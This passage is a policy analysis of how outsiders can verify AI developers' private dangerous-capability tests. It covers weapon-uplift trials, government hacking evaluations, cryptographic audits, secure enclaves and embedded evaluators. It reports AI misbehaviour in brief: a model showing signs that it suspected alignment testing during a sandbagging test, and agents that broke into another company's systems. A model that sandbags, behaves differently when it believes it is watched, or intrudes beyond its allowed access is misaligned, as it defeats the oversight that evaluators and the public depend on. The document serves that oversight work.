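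The team divided participants into three groups. One planned with only an ordinary search engine, one planned with the model from the start, and one planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model's help on the second. This measures the model's uplift both for people planning from scratch and for people improving a plan they already have. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had helped.

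The team counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale, the rise was statistically significant after correcting for testing many scores, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones.

| Type of weapon | Plans made with the model | Share with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
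| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction about as often for chemical weapons as for radiological ones, but produced material uplift only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now expected of models and doesn't distinguish dangerous ones. This is direct evidence, although from plans on paper, that a model can be knowledgeable about a weapon without materially helping a novice.

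Readers can tell from the design alone that some of the measured improvement may come from extra time, because the people who revised their plans with the model had a second day to work on them, and nobody spent a second day revising without it. The team's strict rule partly compensates, since it also required uplift in plans written from scratch. But under the same rule, the team recorded no material uplift for chemical weapons, because the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not their science. A developer with a looser rule might have reported material uplift.

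The team described the model only as a pre-release frontier model, so customers can't tell which product the results apply to. It was presumably one of Amazon's, because the company says it responded by adding training data aimed at the radiological problem and updating its content filters. The team reports in one sentence of the conclusion, without figures, that the altered model no longer crossed the thresholds. The group sizes add up to 531 people instead of 527, a difference too small to affect the results.

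System cards combine such private evidence with a judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, then score how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI included the exercise in the system cards, but outsiders have neither the scenarios nor that version of the model. They also have no downloadable test for checking Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 5 doesn't cross the company's CB-2 threshold.

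| Report | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Meta on Code World Model | Scores on the public tests, using the downloadable model and the published settings | Scores on Meta's own biology tests and hacking templates |
| Gupta and colleagues on an unnamed model | Who could take part, how experts graded plans, what counted as uplift | Which model it was, individual plans and grades, the retest |
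| Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 | How Anthropic defines its thresholds and which ones it says the model has reached | Whether the model could replace a world-class specialist |

### Tests that developers commission

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes three uses for outside testers: confirming the developer's own work, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. It says that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, and that few organisations can do them rigorously and securely.

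Confirmation includes replication. According to the Forum, outside assessors sometimes re-run a full set of tests, but more often they repeat results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This can expose coding errors, biased scoring and models whose scores shift with small changes to the prompt. The Forum also acknowledges that a near-identical model and complete documentation are often hard to get, and that replication may not be feasible where it would reveal company secrets. Assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, and the developer decides when to involve them and how deeply.

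For open-ended testing, in which assessors choose their own methods, the Forum's idea of an outsider can include the company's own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. They may do good work, but a reader would want to know that they were employees. The Forum left for future work how to fund assessors sustainably and what rules should govern the sharing of their findings.

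OpenAI addressed both three months later. It says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and that some decline. It also says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, though an assessor who hopes for another contract still has some reason to avoid offending the client.

OpenAI has final approval over what its outside assessors publish, as it did with GPT-5's outside testers. OpenAI says it reviews their work to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it released give it broader control. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research if they submit it to OpenAI for written approval before publication, and the excerpts don't list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. They also define confidential information to include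 the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

Under one of the excerpts, information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years, and non-commercial work on the released model needs no approval. An assessor who disagrees with OpenAI can therefore repeat the test after launch, but not on the version with safeguards turned off.

OpenAI has allowed awkward findings to be published. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples Apollo found signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI cites this result as a reason for caution. Readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved, so they can't know whether it blocked or softened other findings.

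A review of a developer's methods can be more useful than a second score. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to behave as badly as possible and invited outsiders to criticise the procedure, since few of them had the computing infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI then changed the procedure, published which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers objected to, though they still can't verify the scores.

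In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", the claim they are testing, the exact system, its tools and safeguards, the computing budget, and their checks for problems such as contamination and refusals. A private score reported without its budget is weak evidence of the most a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

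OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, because a bare interface may understate what users can achieve. This is reasonable for a hazard test, where a score that is too low is the dangerous error, but it also gives the company some influence over how outsiders test its models. The guidance doesn't cover who pays or who approves publication.

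### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Government testers depend less on developers' money, and they don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded one, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own cloud servers. Its July 2026 assessment used nine capability benchmarks, eight public and one private (PortBench). Two of the nine, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive (a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles), measure hacking.

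CAISI used mostly private tests for security and safeguards. One measures whether an attacker can hijack a model that is working through someone's email, calendar and documents. Another consists of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, so each request is worth more than three percentage points and small differences between models mean little. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, but it never refused to help on ten tasks from the public ExploitBench, which ask for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

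The private biology test measures how often a model complies with sensitive requests and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. None of the nine capability benchmarks tests hazardous biology. CAISI's results therefore show that GLM-5.2 complies with sensitive biology requests more often than American models do, but not how dangerous its answers are.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on two public tests, in graduate-level science and mathematics, to check that it had set up the model correctly. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics test, Z.ai's prompt, without which scores were 5–10% lower. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had reported no results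 on hacking, security or safeguards for CAISI to compare with its own.

To rank models, CAISI combines the benchmarks using a simple form of item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues used on biology tasks. This form assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and CAISI converts each ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model needn't have taken every test, because its results on some tasks indicate how it would do on others of known difficulty. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about level in hacking with Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

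CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives values of 800 for DeepSeek and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

An overall rating can hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, a public science test, and on all three mathematics tests, yet its overall rating was 199 points lower because CAISI weighted five subjects equally and DeepSeek was well behind in hacking, abstract reasoning and software. Someone who cared mainly about science would rank the two differently. Tests on which every model scores high also do little to distinguish them. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models that CAISI lists scored above 90% on four of the nine benchmarks, so most of the information must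 come from the other five benchmarks, one of which is private.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights, and updated the page on 12 August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and the agencies say they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

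On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest stage of an attack on any of the 41 flaws. At that stage, called arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable American models reached it on 20 flaws on average.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines on which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They add that the simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the goal.

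An exam can't provide this kind of evidence, which is valuable whether or not outsiders can repeat it. But the agencies' overall ranking of Kimi K3 is less certain, because they estimated its hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and rated other models on more tasks in more areas. They disclose this and give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

### Whether outsiders could rebuild the rankings

An outsider with enough computing power could check part of the GLM-5.2 ranking by running several open-weight models through the same tests. The model's weights and eight of the capability benchmarks are public, and CAISI gives the token budgets, model format and software it used. The ExploitBench scores would be harder to reproduce, because CAISI rewrote that benchmark to run in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, and the original version might give different scores.

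The agencies' own figures show how much such details can matter. On 8 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint page gave 24% for the same model and benchmark without explaining the change. The difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, though it doesn't alter any conclusion.

Outsiders can't reproduce the American models' scores, because CAISI tested those models with the companies' filters switched off and ordinary customers get them switched on. CAISI left each model's refusal training in place, so even these scores may understate what the models can do. The Kimi K3 page also doesn't name the American models behind its averages, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, which reported an average ExploitBench score of 76.2%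 for them. The highest score in the GLM-5.2 assessment was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Either the unnamed models are stronger or the agencies tested them differently, and readers can't tell which.

Outsiders also can't reproduce the combined ratings, because fitting them requires each model's result on each task and the published tables give only totals. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks. In May 2026 CAISI promised fuller accounts of its method and of PortBench. The GLM-5.2 assessment has a one-page explanation of the method and a short description of PortBench.

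Published criticism of the two 2026 assessments seems scarce, as do replies from the Chinese developers, but there are grounds for suspicion. When CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation came out in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing it as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI that showed American dominance. Such language makes it harder for CAISI to persuade foreign readers, and a private benchmark on which Chinese models do badly is an obvious target for criticism.

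The best answer to that suspicion comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by result. One of the three on which DeepSeek clearly lagged was the public CTF-Archive, where CAISI estimated its score at 32% from a subset of the tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5. Anyone can run the public puzzles on DeepSeek's weights and check part of the disagreement without trusting either side.

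AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on its own hacking tasks and simulated networks once the weights were released, as it had done for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results would add evidence from a second private suite but would not give outsiders any more tests to run.

### Counting public and private tests

Counts of the tests in successive reports only partly support the idea that developers once relied on public benchmarks and have moved away from them. Much of the worry about private testing assumes that this shift happened.

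| Report | Date | Tests counted | Questions anyone can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | 2024 | 3 multiple-choice tests related to laboratory work | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Spring 2025 | 4 biology tests | 1, in a rewritten format |
| Meta, Code World Model | May 2026 | 10 chemical and biological tests | 5 |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 2026 | 5 chemical and biological knowledge tests | 1 |
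| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 4 chemical and biological tests | 1 |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 capability benchmarks | 8 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 capability benchmarks | 7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 capability benchmarks | 8 |

OpenAI's share of public tests fell from two out of three to one out of four, and that one was its rewritten version of ProtocolQA. Of the other three, VCT is available by arrangement and two were presumably private, like most such tests in Epoch AI's survey. But the 2024 count leaves out the card's expert comparisons and WMDP, which OpenAI ran without publishing a score. Two cards a few months apart can't establish a trend. OpenAI's later cards, up to the autumn of 2026, would need the same count to show a steady move towards private tests.

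In other developers' 2026 reports, the share ranges from a fifth to a half, which looks more like a difference between companies than a change over time. CAISI's capability tests have stayed almost entirely public, although they cover mathematics and software as well as hazards.

Counting tests also gives each one equal weight. All three of the tests that Meta classes as high-risk are private, so the half that outsiders can check matters less for Meta's conclusion about weapons. CAISI's public total includes the four benchmarks on which every listed model scored above 90%. The public share is smaller than the table shows if we count only the tests that still separate the strongest models, or those that come closest to a real attack.

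## Ways to check a private test

A developer that keeps a test private can still let outsiders check part of the result. An independent body can inspect the evidence and vouch for it, a second tester can run the same questions, and cryptography can stop anyone from changing the questions or results afterwards. Each of these methods still requires the public to trust someone.

| Method | What the public sees | Whom the public must still trust | Use so far |
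|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement, sometimes with a redacted report | The body that signs it | Yes, mostly on subjects other than hazard scores |
| Lending the questions | A second score | The borrower, and the lender's choice of borrower | Yes, for VCT |
| Practice set plus hidden official set | Sample questions and an official grade | Whoever holds the hidden set | Yes, for chatbot safety |
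| Two institutions, one hidden set | Two scores | Whoever wrote the questions | Rarely |
| Hash commitment and random sample | A fingerprint of the test, and the result of a spot check | Whoever opens the sample | Apparently not for hazard tests |
| Secure hardware | A score signed by a chip | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access to it | Pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A score and a proof that anyone can verify | Whoever wrote the test | Research demonstrations |
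| Evaluators inside the company | A report that the company may redact | The evaluators, and the company's choice of what to show them | Yes, since 2026 |

### Attestation

An attestation requires the least from a developer. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard accepts one in place of sensitive details, but a vague attestation is worth little, because "We reviewed the evaluation" could describe a month's work or an afternoon's reading. For a hazard score, the signatory should say which version of the model it examined, whether it read the questions and the model's answers, whether it re-ran any of the questions and, if so, how closely its results matched the developer's.

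METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much an attestation can leave out, though it examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, not hazardous knowledge. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts METR's summary in German, but the site is unreliable, so the details need checking against METR's original. According to the repost, METR's staff had extensive access from 12 August to 29 October and were free to publish their overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

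METR published a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. A benchmark score should be easier to vouch for, because anyone with the questions, the model's answers and the answer key can count the correct answers.

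### Lending the questions

The owner of a private test can lend it to researchers who agree to keep it secret. SecureBio does this with VCT, so Meta and Reflection AI could both run it. The borrower sees the whole test, and the public gets a score from someone other than the developer. But the lender decides who may borrow the test, so it could refuse its critics, and a loan agreement could restrict what borrowers publish.

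A private test is also hard to keep secret when the model is closed. A borrower has to send every question to the developer's servers, so the developer could store the questions and train its next model on them. A contract can forbid this, but the borrower can't easily check that the developer complies. With an open-weight model, the borrower can run the test on its own machines.

Two institutions that run the same hidden questions can catch each other's mistakes if they work separately. OpenAI's and SecureBio's separate runs of o1 and o3 on VCT came close to this, and comparing them suggested that OpenAI's easier answer format had affected the results. The American and British government testers worked together on Kimi K3 and published joint findings, so those findings can't show how closely two independent runs would have agreed. If the questions are poor, both institutions will get the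 same misleading score.

### A practice set and a hidden official set

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot responds safely to prompts in 12 categories of harm, including indiscriminate weapons. Developers can practise on 12,000 prompts, and anyone can download a sample of 1,200 of them. MLCommons keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test, and grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent by comparing the system's share of unsafe responses with that of reference models.

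Developers and outsiders can use practice scores to find faults in their own set-up before the official test. A large gap between a practice score and an official one suggests that the developer has trained on the practice prompts. The public has to trust MLCommons to keep the official prompts secret and grade the responses fairly, and its members include companies whose models it might test.

AILuminate measures whether a model behaves safely rather than what it knows, so it can't replace a hazard benchmark. But the same design would work for hazardous knowledge, and WMDP could use it with the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld. An official tester could test a new model on both the public and the withheld questions and publish both scores. A much higher score on the withheld questions would suggest that the developer had trained the model to fail the public ones.

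The test would need more questions to detect small score gaps. At a score near 50%, the standard error on 122 questions is about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than about nine points could be luck. With 1,000 hidden questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The hidden questions would also have to be as hard as the public ones. WMDP's may not be, since Li and colleagues withheld them for being more sensitive.

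### Committing to a test in advance

A developer can use a cryptographic hash function to prove that it didn't change a private test after seeing the results. The function turns any file into a short string of characters, 64 in the case of the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file that gives the same string.

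For a test of 300 questions, the procedure could run like this:

1. Before testing, the developer attaches a random code to each question and its answer, hashes each one and publishes the 300 strings. The code matters because otherwise someone who guessed a question could hash the guess and confirm it.
2. The developer runs the test, then publishes the mark for each question ("question 17: wrong") and a second hash covering the model's reply to that question.
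3. A source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw, then picks 20 of the 300 questions.
4. The developer opens those 20 to an auditor, handing over the question, the answer key, the reply and the codes. The auditor hashes them, compares the strings with the published ones and marks the replies again.

The public sees the strings and the auditor's finding. Anyone can confirm that the developer published the strings before the draw, but they have to trust the auditor's marking. The developer could publish the 20 questions if they weren't too dangerous, but it would then have to replace them.

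Suppose the developer has falsely marked 30 right answers as wrong, lowering the score by ten points, perhaps from 50% to 40%. The auditor misses this only if all 20 sampled questions come from the 270 with honest marks. The chance of that is

(270/300) × (269/299) × … × (251/281) ≈ 0.11

so the audit finds at least one false result with a probability of about 89%. Finding one is enough to discredit the score, though it doesn't show how many others are false.

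| False results out of 300 | Effect on the score | Chance that a sample of 20 finds one | Chance that a sample of 40 finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 point | 19% | 35% |
| 15 | 5 points | 65% | 89% |
| 30 | 10 points | 89% | 99% |

An audit is therefore likely to miss small falsehoods, which matters when a score is just below a threshold. The auditor can easily improve the odds by sampling only questions marked wrong, because a developer that wants a lower score can only gain by marking right answers as wrong. In the example, 180 of the 300 questions are marked wrong, and a sample of 20 of them would include a falsely marked one about 98% of the time.

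The auditor should mark the recorded replies as well as asking the model again, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. In the HELM comparison, two runs of the same test agreed on about 92% of items. At that rate, at least one of 20 repeated questions would come out differently about four times in five, even if the developer had reported everything truthfully. But the recorded replies could be invented, so an auditor with access to the model should also repeat the questions and check whether more answers differ than chance would produce.

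Even a perfect audit of this kind shows only that the developer reported its own test truthfully. All 300 marks could be correct even if the questions were too easy to separate models or harder than the real task, or if the developer had used a weak prompt, given the model no tools or trained it to do badly. A developer could also commit to ten tests and mention only the one with the most reassuring result. A public register of every commitment would expose that. The 20 opened questions would give the auditor some idea of the test's quality, but 20 is a small sample to judge it by.

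Hash commitments are an old technique, and computing them for 300 questions takes a fraction of a second. No developer seems to have used one for a published hazard score, possibly because a developer gains little by offering proof that nobody has asked for.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a private test without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. They run the test program in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The developer sends in an encrypted model, the tester sends in encrypted questions, and only the score comes out. The chip also signs a report containing a hash of the software it loaded. If the enclave hashes the model and the questions too, outsiders can check that the score came from the model and questions with those hashes.

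*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which the model and the test each stayed hidden from the other side. The pilot was a proof of concept, not a safety assessment of a leading model.

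Running a test in an enclave takes little extra computing. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that the chip's secure mode slowed most typical language-model queries by only a few per cent. The engineering is harder, because the developer has to adapt its software to the enclave and the two sides have to agree on every line of code that runs inside it.

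Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, which a developer has when it tests its model in its own data centre. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. A dishonest developer could use such keys to forge a chip's signature. Running the test at a neutral data centre would reduce this risk.

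### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs, and it relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer would first publish hashes of the model and the questions, then prove a statement like "the model with this hash, given the questions with that hash, gets 62% of them right". Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the model's parameters or any of the questions.

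*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proved how well models performed on test data while keeping their parameters secret. Producing the proof is the slow step. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The original WMDP scoring method needs one pass per question, so at that speed all 3,668 questions would take about 38 days. Today's leading models are far larger, and a model that reasons before answering makes thousands of passes per question. Newer methods are probably faster, but a full proof for a leading model with its reasoning switched on still looks impractical.

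Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves share the limits of a hash commitment. They can show that a stated model was run on a stated test, but not that the test measures danger, that the prompts brought out the model's full ability, or that the company sells the model it tested. An outsider could check the last point only if the company also proved that its public service ran a model with the same fingerprint.

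### Levels of audit

Cryptography can't show whether a test was worth running, so a person with enough access has to judge that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

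| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, the peak of practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and assesses more of the company's systems and processes | No |
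| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

These assurance levels describe how confident readers can be in the conclusion, while the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose describe what evaluators can do with the model. An auditor could have deep access to a model and still depend on the company's word about how it ran its private biology tests.

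Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A hazard score would then stop supporting claims about a product once the company replaced the model version tested. They would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, but auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company had picked. For a rule-out claim, letting auditors choose the measures matters more than having them check that the developer scored its own test correctly.

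### The pledges of September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the leading developers promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic said in September that it would embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The accord is voluntary, and agreeing to use an auditor doesn't by itself commit a company to publishing the findings.

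Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the strongest argument for this kind of access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A public hazard benchmark doesn't cover those internal models or company procedures either.

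The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a warning about relying on access alone. An evaluator who is given access may still lack the time or methods to reach a sound conclusion, or permission to show readers the reasons for it. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had some of these problems. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

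Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, also argues that access isn't enough by itself, and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Benchmarks make tests easier to repeat. If an embedded evaluator runs a fixed set of questions, another evaluator can run the same set a year later and compare the results. General impressions of the company's safety practices are much harder to compare.

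### What evaluators got by December 2026

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It said SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

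OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Access to versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
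| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

None of the four has announced plans to re-run a biology or hacking benchmark. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. Those assessments won't make it easier for readers to check OpenAI's private hazard scores. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate to re-run a benchmark is SecureBio, which made VCT.

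Critics said OpenAI had given much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI has since fired, was its technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

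In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce confirms the critics' main point, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot's terms still include several protections that would suit a hazard test. Transluce will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It controls the content of its report apart from the redactions and the ban on results for internal models, and it can say so if redactions meaningfully affected the conclusions. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

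Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which seems a fair reading of the terms. The more useful measure will be what the evaluators publish in 2027 and whether OpenAI changes anything in response. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little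 influence on companies' decisions. It proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. A rule-out claim with a stated threshold would suit that approach well.

### Conflicts of interest

Evaluators depend on the companies they judge for access and often for payment. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

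Current arrangements meet these conditions unevenly. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, and he relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, which appears to conflict with the letter's rule on other significant business.

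The people who write the rules also have a stake in them. Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, which has since accepted one of OpenAI's pilots. He also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, along with staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would gain work if audits became standard. This doesn't make their proposals wrong, and few people outside those organisations know the work well enough to write them. To limit conflicts of interest, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

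Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has proposed seven principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. The delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a way past the filters on weapons questions, because publishing it early would help attackers. When a benchmark score is disputed, there is usually nothing to fix, and a long delay would only keep the disagreement private while customers use the model.

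### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't name a biology or hacking benchmark or set a passing score. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched and found nobody qualified.

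The full results go to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more information and commission its own evaluation of a model. Under the Code, companies publish a summary of their model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The public could therefore learn that a company had tested a model for biological risk and judged the risk acceptable, without learning the score or the name of the test.

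California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, relies on publication instead of auditing. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer still chooses the tests and writes the summary.

Illinois's bill SB 315 and a separate California measure on AI auditors have since addressed auditing directly. Whether such laws help anyone check a hazard score depends on what auditors must check and what the public learns from the audit. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company followed its own safety policy could approve a badly designed private test, because the policy may have promised exactly that test. If the public learns only that an audit took place, someone who doubts the score will have no more to examine than before.
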